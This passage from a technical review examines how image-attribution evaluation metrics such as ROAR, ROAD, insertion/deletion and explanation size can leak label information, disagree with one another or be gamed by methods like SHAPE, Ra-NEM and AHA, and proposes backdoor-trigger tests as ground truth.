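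The leak may also partly explain Hooker and colleagues' most surprising result, that Integrated Gradients did worse than random. A random mask contains no information about the label, but a mask from Integrated Gradients can contain a lot. The retrained network could use this information to classify more images correctly, which would make Integrated Gradients look worse than random even if it had removed more of the useful pixels. The experiment with masks alone used CIFAR-10, so the size of the effect on ImageNet is uncertain.

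### Filling in the missing pixels

Rong and colleagues' alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), makes the mask harder to see. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If the direct neighbours have values of 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 and the diagonal ones are all 0.4, the missing pixel gets 2.2/6 + 1.6/12 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the software solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot detect the exact averages.

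ROAD also skips the retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. With this filling, the ranking of the eight methods was nearly the same with and without retraining. The rank correlation was 0.84 when removing the most relevant pixels first and 0.94 when removing the least relevant first. With the mean colour, the correlations were only 0.15 and 0.09.

The filling also made the two orders of removal agree better. A good map should cause a fast drop in accuracy when the most relevant pixels are removed first and a slow one when the least relevant are removed first. The rank correlation between the two results rose from 0.01 with the mean colour and no retraining to 0.58 with ROAD. On Food-101, however, ROAD slightly reduced this agreement, and the differences between methods were often very small.

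Rong and colleagues trained a generative network to fill gaps in CIFAR-10 pictures, and its fillings were the hardest to tell from original pixels. But it invented details, such as new patterns on a dog's coat, and left visible flaws when 90% of the pixels were missing. It also needed its own training and tuning. Without retraining the classifier, the correlation between the two orders of removal was −0.07, no better than with the mean colour. A more realistic filling therefore does not guarantee a more consistent test. The invented details can also be evidence for a label, and the test then partly measures what the generative network has learned.

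ROAD's simpler filling has a similar weakness. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually alike, with a correlation of 0.89 in CIFAR-10, so averaging restores much of a single missing pixel, but it cannot restore the middle of a large missing area. If two maps identify equally important pixels, the one whose top-ranked pixels are more scattered will appear worse because the filling restores most of what was removed.

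### Why blurred maps score better

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show how strongly the arrangement of the removed pixels affects ROAR. They compared two random rankings on photographs of 200 bird species, one that removed scattered pixels and one that removed a single rectangle of the same total area. The table shows the accuracy of the retrained networks.

| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
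|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

Neither ranking contains information about a classifier, yet the rectangle would score far better under ROAR. The rectangle removes whole parts of the bird, while scattered gaps leave every part partly visible. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two most successful techniques appeared to remove whole objects, so the same effect may explain some of their success.

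Song and colleagues also blurred existing maps before running the tests. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the classifier. In the 2026 version of their paper, blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78. Taking the highest score in each small neighbourhood, which also makes a map smoother, improved the ROAR result in 74 comparisons and the ROAD result in 76.

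These counts alone do not prove that the tests are biased, because blurring can make a noisy map more accurate by averaging out the noise. The comparison of random rankings is stronger evidence of bias, because neither ranking had any accuracy to improve.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. With Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP (a faster way to estimate SHAP values), accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation, which produce smooth maps, did much better. The paper's own method did slightly worse than those two, but matched them when its maps were smoothed.

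### Classifiers that can handle missing pixels

Another solution is to use a classifier that can work with part of a picture missing. A vision transformer divides the picture into squares, turns each one into a list of numbers called a token, and processes the tokens as a set. Jain and colleagues removed squares by dropping their tokens, so they didn't need a replacement value for the missing pixels. The transformer usually kept its label even when large parts of the picture were missing, and when the label changed, the new one was usually related to the original.

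The LIME comparison also gave a sensible result. Dropping squares in the order of the transformer's own ranking changed its label fastest, followed by the ranking from a second copy of the transformer. ResNet-50's ranking and a random ranking had little effect. Part of the improvement comes from the transformer's design, because it was also less affected than ResNet-50 when the researchers blacked out the squares instead of dropping them.

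Dropping tokens works poorly for rankings of individual pixels. Jain and colleagues drop a token if any part of its square is missing. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 squares of 256 pixels each. If a map's top 2% of pixels were scattered at random, removing them would drop about 195 of the 196 tokens. The method suits maps that score whole regions. Convolutional networks such as VGG16 cannot use it.

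A convolutional network can instead be trained on masked images. Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with a random half of the squares blacked out, and masking could then distinguish the network's own LIME ranking from the others. Unlike ROAR, this method needs only one round of training for all the maps, and its random masks contain no information about the label. But a map of the retrained network may not be accurate for the original network that developers wanted to explain. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a proxy model based on the same idea, in which each pixel is randomly masked with a probability of 50%.

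That objection doesn't apply if the network people use was itself trained on masked pictures. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) train a classifier together with a second network that selects which parts of each picture to keep. They fill the rest with random noise that has the same mean and variability as the picture. The classifier trains on both the masked and the complete picture, with a penalty if its internal representations of the two differ. Another penalty pushes the mask's values towards 0 or 1, with a target average of about 0.29. They report nearly normal accuracy on five classification tasks.

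The classifier makes its prediction from the masked picture, so the visible part is sufficient for that prediction. However, the method cannot explain an existing classifier, and training the two networks together creates another way for the label to leak. The second network sees the complete picture, so it could learn to encode the label in the shape of the mask. Training a separate network on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did, would show how much information about the label the masks contain.

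### Small pixel sets that mean nothing to people

*Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies* (Carter et al., 2021) reports that classifiers can stay confident when given only a small set of pixels that means nothing to people. The paper calls this overinterpretation. An attribution map that ranked those pixels first would score very well on explanation size.

Such a map may be a bad explanation. A picture has a huge number of possible pixel sets, and a search may find one that happens to produce the right label against a black background. Those pixels might have little effect on the classifier's output for the complete photograph.

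Alternatively, the map may be faithful and the classifier flawed, as Sun and colleagues concluded about the man in the cowboy hat. The classifier may have learned a pattern, such as a texture or a strip of background, that predicts the label in its training pictures but not elsewhere. A strange set of pixels can also be valid evidence, since Hooker and colleagues trained networks that could label most ImageNet pictures correctly from a random tenth of the pixels.

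If the classifier gives the same pixels the same label when the baseline changes from black to grey or noise, the label probably doesn't depend on one particular kind of masking. Researchers can also train a new network on the small sets of pixels and test it on new pictures. If its accuracy is high, and a network trained only on the sets' outlines does much worse, the sets contain real information about the label. Neither test proves that the original classifier relied on those pixels when it was given the whole picture.

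Kelly and colleagues, who compared sufficient sets across 15 networks, accept that almost every masked image their tool creates is unlike the training data. They set masked pixels to zero after preprocessing, so the masked area is not necessarily black. If preprocessing subtracts the mean colour, for example, zero corresponds to the mean colour. They argue that a network's ability to label such images sensibly is itself informative, because it shows how well the network handles unfamiliar input. On this view, a small sufficient set is a sign of robustness to masking.

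This is a reasonable way to use explanation size to compare classifiers, but part of the evidence for it is circular, because the tool only reports sets that get the original label. Kelly and colleagues also point out that the sets almost always lie inside or overlap the outline a person drew around the object. The tool doesn't require this, so it is better evidence that the networks are responding to the object, although a set can overlap the outline and still lie mostly outside it.

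## Whether the measures agree, and whether they can be gamed

Unfamiliar masked images are not the only reason why measures disagree. A linear classifier has no trouble with masking, because hiding a feature removes exactly that feature's contribution from the score, whatever else is visible. Yet explanation size, the blackening test and c-Eval can still favour different maps. Suppose a classifier predicts the positive class when this score is above zero:

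f(x) = 4x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − 2.5

For the input (0.2, 3, 0.5), the features contribute 0.8, 3 and 1, so the score is 2.3. If masking sets a feature to zero, the Shapley ranking is x₂, x₃, x₁. Gradient saliency depends only on the weights, so its ranking is x₁, x₃, x₂.

| Measure | Shapley ranking | Gradient ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Score as features are restored | 0.5 | −1.7, −0.7, 2.3 |
| Features needed to keep the class | 1 | 3 |
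| Score as features are masked | −0.7 | 1.5, 0.5, −2.5 |
| Features masked before the class changes | 1 | 3 |
| c-Eval with the top feature held fixed (higher is better) | 0.51 | 1.03 |
| Smallest change to the top feature alone that alters the class (lower is better) | 2.30 | 0.58 |

The c-Eval scores use the formula for linear classifiers, with no limits on the input values. The score is 2.3/√(4² + 2²), or 0.51, when x₂ (the Shapley choice) is fixed, and 2.3/√(1² + 2²), or 1.03, when x₁ (the gradient choice) is fixed. With nothing fixed, the smallest change that alters the class is 2.3/√21, or 0.50. Fixing the Shapley choice therefore makes the classifier hardly any harder to attack, while fixing the gradient choice makes it about twice as hard.

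As with the three-pixel model, each measure favours a different notion of importance. If all three input values were 1, however, the contributions would equal the weights and the two rankings would be identical. Two measures can therefore agree on one picture and disagree on another, even with the same classifier and attribution methods.

### Size, insertion and deletion on the same maps

Chockler and colleagues computed explanation size and the insertion and deletion areas for the same maps, so we can check how far these measures agree on real networks. They compared ReX with eight other tools on ResNet50, a vision transformer (ViT) and ConvNext-Large, although one tool, layer-wise relevance propagation, ran only on ResNet50. The pictures came from ImageNet, two collections with hand-drawn object outlines (VOC2012 and ECSSD) and a set the researchers made by covering parts of ImageNet pictures.

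For every tool, the researchers restored pixels in the order the tool ranked them until the network's original label returned. They also divided the area under each insertion and deletion curve by the network's confidence on the complete image. An insertion score can therefore exceed 1 if the network is more confident on partly restored images than on the complete one.

The table shows seven of the tools on ResNet50 and ImageNet. GradientSHAP estimates Shapley values from gradients.

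| Tool | Explanation size (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 0.033 | 1.110 | 0.340 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.049 | 1.006 | 0.407 |
| LIME | 0.065 | 0.987 | 0.331 |
| RISE | 0.103 | 0.890 | 0.373 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.286 | 0.647 | 0.098 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.406 | 0.534 | 0.177 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.669 | 0.255 | 0.265 |

ReX wins on size and GradientSHAP wins on deletion. Ranking all the tools by their published ImageNet averages gives these rank correlations, where a positive number means that two measures tend to prefer the same tools:

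| Network | Size and insertion | Size and deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.98 | −0.58 |
| ViT | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| ConvNext | 1.00 | −0.38 |

Size and insertion rank the tools almost identically, as expected, because both restore pixels in the same order and confidence usually rises around the time the label returns. ReX's good insertion scores therefore add little to the evidence from its small explanations. The deletion results do add evidence, and on two of the three networks they tend to give better scores to the tools with larger explanations.

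Chockler and colleagues built ReX, which optimises something close to explanation size. It is designed to give a pixel more credit when the smallest sufficient set containing that pixel is smaller. The other tools were designed for other purposes, so comparing them by explanation size tests them on a task that only ReX was designed for.

### What the default settings did to KernelSHAP

Chockler and colleagues ran every tool at its default settings, and took all of them except ReX and RISE from the software library Captum. They do not list KernelSHAP's settings, but their results suggest its ranking was close to random.

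If a ranking is random, insertion and deletion both leave a random set of pixels visible at every step, so their areas should be about equal when they use the same baseline. Across all 12 combinations of network and dataset, the two areas differ by at most 0.01 for KernelSHAP and by at least 0.03 for every other method.

The covered pictures provide a second sign that KernelSHAP's ranking may be close to random. The share of its explanation that lies outside the covered area is 91.9% for ResNet50, 91.9% for ViT and 91.8% for ConvNext. A random ranking would give about the same figure for all three, equal to the share of the picture that is uncovered. A map that described the network would probably vary more between such different networks.

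The likely cause is too few samples for too many features. KernelSHAP's regression has one coefficient per feature, so treating each pixel of a 224 by 224 picture as a feature gives 50,176 coefficients. Determining them without further assumptions requires at least that many masked copies of the picture. Grouping the pixels into segments would reduce the number of coefficients to perhaps a hundred.

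Chockler and colleagues suggest that KernelSHAP may not be naturally suited to explaining images. Their experiment can't support that conclusion if KernelSHAP's estimates were mostly noise. A fairer test would group the pixels and increase the number of samples until the ranking stopped changing.

### The covered pictures

Chockler and colleagues made the covered pictures, which they call "Photobombing" images, by placing black patches on ImageNet pictures in positions that did not change the label. They reasoned that a patch should contribute little to the prediction, so a good explanation should mostly avoid it.

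ReX's explanations lay 97.4% outside the patch on ResNet50, 95.5% on ViT and 97.5% on ConvNext. The other tools scored between 85% and 92%. If KernelSHAP's ranking was random, its score of about 92% is the level expected by chance, which implies that the patches covered about 8% of each picture. Only ReX scored clearly above that level. Grad-CAM scored 85% on ResNet50, perhaps because it credits a single smooth region that includes both an object and the patch in front of it.

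This result is better evidence for ReX than the small size of its explanations, because a tool can't improve its percentage just by selecting fewer pixels. However, it may depend on how ReX masks pixels. If the masking value were also black, restoring the patch would change nothing, and ReX would avoid the patch automatically. Patches with a texture or a bright colour would be a stronger test.

Comparing the explanations with human-drawn outlines gives a less consistent result. On ResNet50, 64% of ReX's explanation lay inside the object in VOC2012, compared with 32% for Grad-CAM, but on ECSSD Grad-CAM led by 67% to 62%. Like other outline-based tests, this one measures plausibility more directly than faithfulness.

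### The case against deletion scores

Chockler and colleagues argue that a low deletion score is not a sign of a good map. Many pictures contain several separate sets of pixels that are each sufficient for the label. They say the confidence falls quickly only if a map identifies one of these sets and then ranks the remaining pixels almost at random, which breaks up the other sets. If the map also identifies the other sets, the deletion test removes them one after another, and the confidence falls slowly.

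One example is a picture of starfish with an insertion score of 0.97 and a deletion score of 0.32. ReX's map of this picture has four peaks, each of which yields a sufficient set. A picture of a bison, whose map has one peak, has a deletion score of 0.1.

To see where this argument holds, suppose a picture contains four starfish, each covering ten patches, and a classifier predicts "starfish" whenever all ten patches of at least one starfish are visible.

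| Ranking | Patches needed to keep the label | Patches masked to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Each starfish in full before the next | 10 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| One starfish in full, then the rest at random | 10 of 40 | 15 of 40 on average |
| One patch from each starfish in turn | 37 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

The ranking that lists each starfish in full contains more correct information than the one that becomes random, but it does much worse on deletion. Chockler and colleagues are right to that extent. However, the ranking that takes a patch from each starfish in turn also marks all four, and it does best on deletion. The test penalises listing one starfish in full before the next, and a map with four equally high peaks could do well because its top pixels would come from all four.

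Their argument also can't fully explain why tools differ on the same pictures. If one visible patch were enough for the label, changing it would require masking all 40 patches, whatever the ranking. This would explain a higher score on starfish than on bison, but it would affect every tool equally. On the same ImageNet pictures with ResNet50, GradientSHAP scored 0.098 and ReX scored 0.340.

Another possible reason is that deleting pixels by individual rank masks scattered points, which can confuse a network without removing the object. GradientSHAP, Integrated Gradients and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients had the three lowest deletion scores on ImageNet for every network. To test which reason is right, Chockler and colleagues could group the pictures by the number of separate sufficient sets that ReX finds. ReX's disadvantage should largely disappear on pictures with one set if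 their argument is correct, but remain if scattered masking is the cause.

In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022), Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues removed pictures with more than one marked object before testing eight methods on ten networks. Grad-CAM was among the best three on deletion, whereas in the ReX comparison it came last of nine on ResNet50 and ImageNet. This fits the view that deletion is harder for maps like Grad-CAM's when a picture contains several objects. But Nourelahi and colleagues also tuned the settings of several methods, and half of their networks had been trained to resist adversarial examples, so the number of objects may not be the reason for the difference.

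### How reliable the measures are

The same study found that ordinary networks score better on insertion and networks trained on adversarial examples score better on deletion, largely because adversarially trained networks are less confident. The ordinary ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 0.89, compared with 0.56 for the adversarially trained version. Both scores are averages of confidence, so halving all of a network's probabilities would make its deletion score look twice as good and its insertion score half as good, with no change to the map. Dividing by the confidence in the complete picture, as Chockler and colleagues did, removes this particular effect.

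*Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) examined whether many more measures agree. It built on Tomsett et al. (2020), who had found that scores depended heavily on how pixels were masked and on whether masking started with the most or the least important ones. Measures meant to assess accuracy did not appear to capture the same property.

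Gevaert and colleagues used 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet. Their measures included Minimal Subset Insertion, which is explanation size counted in pixels, and Minimal Subset Deletion, which counts the pixels masked before the label changes. They correlated each pair of measures, averaged the results over the attribution methods, and found that most correlations were low.

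A low correlation of this kind means that two measures differ on which pictures a method explains well. They could still rank the same method best on average. The ReX comparison bears more directly on which method to choose, although it covers fewer measures.

Gevaert and colleagues also computed the same measure with different fillings. These are the rank correlations on ImageNet:

| Measure | Constant and blur | Constant and random | Blur and random |
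|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation size in pixels | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Pixels masked before the label changes | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Deletion area | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Insertion area | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

They conclude that different fillings mostly provide redundant information and recommend choosing one suitable filling in advance. That is reasonable for deletion, but the correlation for insertion is 0.54, so the choice of filling could still affect the result considerably.

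To test whether a measure ranks methods consistently from one picture to the next, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means that a measure ranks the methods the same way on every picture, and 0 means that the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. If the observed disagreement were 0.6 and chance would produce 0.8, alpha would be 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25. Most measures had low alphas, and insertion was among the least consistent. A comparison on a few pictures is therefore weak evidence, and researchers need a statistical test over many pictures to establish that one method is better.

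Which method scores best can also depend on the dataset. DeepSHAP is a slower method based on DeepLIFT. On ImageNet, it scored better than DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of the images by most measures, but on handwritten digits, DeepLIFT scored better on most images by almost every measure. On handwritten digits, a region-based method, XRAI, also passed the check that randomises a network's weights, but it failed this check on other datasets.

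Some of the disagreement between measures is related to the type of method. On larger images, methods that score whole regions tended to do well on some measures, and methods that score individual pixels on others. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that the two types of method may need different tests. The ReX comparison on ResNet50 has a similar split, in which Grad-CAM and LIME did better on explanation size and most of the gradient methods did better on deletion.

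### Three requirements for a measure

Low agreement does not show which measure is wrong. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose three principles for judging the measures themselves. They work with tables of data, such as medical records, but the principles can be applied to pictures:

- A measure should not always prefer the same explanation when the input changes.
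- It should not always prefer the same explanation when the model changes.
- Its verdict should not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs.

Tests that treat a linear model's weights as the correct explanation fail the first requirement. In the three-feature example, the gradient ranking would count as correct for every input, including those where x₁ is zero and contributes nothing. Rawal and colleagues show that these tests can also fail to detect large changes in the model. If a test checks only the order and signs of two features, an explanation that ranks the first above the second gets the same score whether the model's weights are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98.

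By the same reasoning, c-Eval fails the first requirement on linear classifiers, where it ranks the features with the largest absolute weights highest for every input. Explanation size meets that requirement but can fail the one about unrealistic inputs, because it depends on how the model responds to masked images. Whether c-Eval's failure matters depends on what the map is for. A map meant to show how sensitive a linear model is to each feature should be the same for every input.

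Rawal and colleagues also warn that measures based on changing the input may simply favor methods that change the input in a similar way. Their alternative, AXE, checks how accurately the model's prediction can be recovered from the highest-ranked features, using real examples from the dataset. This avoids masking, but it would be difficult to apply to individual pixels because the same pixel may show a dog's ear in one photograph and grass in the next, whereas a column in a medical table always contains the same kind of information.

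### SHAPE, a map designed to fool the tests

Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2024), in *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?*, set out to show that a map can get good insertion and deletion scores while explaining poorly. Their method, SHAPE, hides parts of a picture at random, as RISE does. It scores a pixel by how far the label's probability falls, on average, when that pixel is hidden:

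SHAPEᵢ = E[ f(x) − f(x ⊙ M) | Mᵢ = 0 ]

The 6,000 masks were made from 7 by 7 grids, with each cell visible 10% of the time. The table gives the average scores on ImageNet pictures.

| Method | ResNet50, insertion | ResNet50, deletion | ResNet101, insertion | ResNet101, deletion | VGG16, insertion | VGG16, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPE | 0.771 | 0.104 | 0.844 | 0.088 | 0.731 | 0.101 |
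| RISE | 0.769 | 0.091 | 0.788 | 0.150 | 0.755 | 0.099 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.684 | 0.223 | 0.687 | 0.174 | 0.614 | 0.118 |

SHAPE beats Grad-CAM in all six columns and RISE in three, yet Chowdhury and colleagues describe most of its maps as impossible for people to interpret. The maps often show patches of high importance spread over the picture, including away from the object. For a picture of a rooster, SHAPE's deletion area was 77% smaller than Grad-CAM's and its insertion area almost 50% larger, although Grad-CAM's map looked much better.

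SHAPE is less different from RISE than this suggests. Let p be the chance that a pixel is visible, a the average probability of the label when it is visible, and b the average when it is hidden. RISE scores the pixel by a, and SHAPE scores it by f(x) − b. The average over all masks is μ = pa + (1 − p)b, which is the same for every pixel. Solving for b gives

SHAPE = f(x) − μ/(1 − p) + [p/(1 − p)] × a

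Only a varies from pixel to pixel, so SHAPE and RISE would rank the pixels identically if they used the same masks and enough of them. The differences between their maps must come from details such as how much of the picture the masks hide, and from chance variation in the masks.

SHAPE is thus a variant of an established attribution method, and it responds to the classifier's behaviour as RISE does. Chowdhury and colleagues call it faithful to the model. They judged its explanations poor by looking at the maps, not by running a study with participants or a test with a known answer. The experiment shows that a map can have good insertion and deletion scores without being plausible. To show that an unfaithful map can also score well, they would need a high-scoring map that gives high ranks to pixels the classifier did not use.

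### Methods trained to get good scores

Researchers have since gone further and trained networks to produce maps that do well on these tests. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, introduce a method called Ra-NEM, which works as follows:

1. The unchanged classifier processes a picture, and a second network turns the classifier's internal representations into a map.
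2. The software picks a random number k and keeps the k highest-ranked pixels.
3. It replaces all other pixels with zeros, a blurred copy of the picture or random noise.
4. It adjusts the second network to increase the classifier's probability for the original label.

Because k is random, the average probability over many steps approximates the area under the insertion curve. Choosing the top k pixels involves sorting, which has no useful gradient, so the software adds random noise to the scores and uses a smooth approximation of the cut-off. After training on 10,000 pictures, the software produces a map in about 0.004 seconds.

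Møller and colleagues define faithfulness as the insertion area minus the deletion area. Averaged over four networks, Ra-NEM scored 0.494 and RISE 0.422. Ra-NEM came first on ResNet50, ConvNeXt and ViT but fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.139 lower than RISE. Møller and colleagues suspect this is because Ra-NEM predicts each map from what it learned during training, without testing the particular picture.

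Masking 16.8% of the pixels in Ra-NEM's order was enough, on average, to change ResNet50's label, compared with 24.2% in RISE's order. But counting pixels until the label changes is so similar to deletion that a method trained to do well on one should do well on the other. Ra-NEM also kept its lead on ConvNeXt when the masked pixels were replaced with zeros, blur or noise, but it had been trained with all three replacements.

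Ra-NEM's maps changed almost completely when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights. They take this as evidence that Ra-NEM relies on the classifier and has not simply learned to outline objects. However, Ra-NEM's second network gets all its information about the picture from the classifier, so scrambling that information would change its output even if it had only learned to outline objects.

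Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train a network on the insertion and deletion scores together. They warn that optimising these scores pixel by pixel could lead the network to exploit fine patterns that target weaknesses of a particular classifier. To reduce this risk, their method, AHA, ranks squares of a grid during training and randomly varies the grid's size and position. It also penalises isolated peaks in the map. They still describe the scores as proxies with known shortcomings.

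The table compares AHA with two other methods on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. TIS removes sets of tokens, and MDA searches for the best order of patches for each picture. For the last two columns, Schinagl and colleagues multiplied each picture by its map, scaled to between 0 and 1, and recorded how the label's score changed.

| Method | Insertion minus deletion (higher is better) | Average drop in score (lower is better) | Pictures with increased confidence (higher is better) |
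|---|---|---|---|
| AHA, refined on each picture | 0.527 | 12.5% | 42.3% |
| TIS | 0.496 | 11.2% | 45.6% |
| AHA | 0.473 | 15.9% | 36.8% |
| MDA | 0.456 | 48.7% | 13.3% |

The refined version of AHA leads on the quantity it was trained to improve, but TIS leads on the other two. MDA, which also optimises insertion and deletion, does far worse than TIS on those two measures, so success on the optimised scores need not carry over to other measures. This doesn't prove that MDA's rankings are unfaithful, because multiplying by the map makes the result depend on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Schinagl and colleagues report that further tests, including ROAD and a comparison with object outlines, confirm AHA's benefits.

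Without refinement, AHA is also limited as a description of a single prediction, because its trained network computes the map from only the picture and the label. If someone damaged the classifier after AHA was trained, the map would stay the same unless the label changed. The refined version avoids this by taking three training steps on the picture, using the classifier's responses.

### Telling a faithful map from a gamed one

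Optimising a score can be legitimate. If a ranking puts the pixels that contributed most first, removing them should lower the confidence quickly and restoring them should raise it quickly. Møller and colleagues argue that anyone who accepts these curves as a measure of faithfulness should welcome a method that optimises them directly. In the three-feature example, optimising explanation size would rank x₂ first, as the Shapley values do.

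The argument works only in one direction, since a good score does not guarantee a faithful ranking. It also assumes that faithfulness means finding the largest contributions. The gradient ranking in the same example correctly describes the classifier's sensitivity, yet it gets the worst possible explanation size.

A real network may also have no single ranking of pixels that is best at every set size. Møller and colleagues prove that the ranking with the largest insertion area contains the best set of every size, but only if each best set includes all the smaller ones. They concede that this condition is unrealistic for many models. In a picture of two dogs, the best small set might be one dog's face, and the best larger set might be the whole other dog. The optimal ranking is then a compromise that depends on how the score weights different sizes.

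One way to detect gaming is to remove pixels in a way that was not used to train the method. For Ra-NEM, this could mean filling gaps from neighbouring pixels or, on a vision transformer, dropping tokens. Most of its lead should remain if the ranking identifies evidence that the classifier uses, but the lead should shrink if the ranking relies on the network's response to black or noisy patches. Repeating the original test on a different network would be less informative, because even a faithful map of one network may be wrong for another.

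A test with a known answer would provide stronger evidence. Researchers could build a backdoor into a classifier, place the trigger at random positions and train the map-producing network only on insertion and deletion, without giving it the trigger's location. A faithful ranking should put pixels from the trigger near the top. If the maps scored well but regularly missed the trigger, the scores would be measuring something other than faithfulness. The main experiments on SHAPE, Ra-NEM and AHA include no such test.
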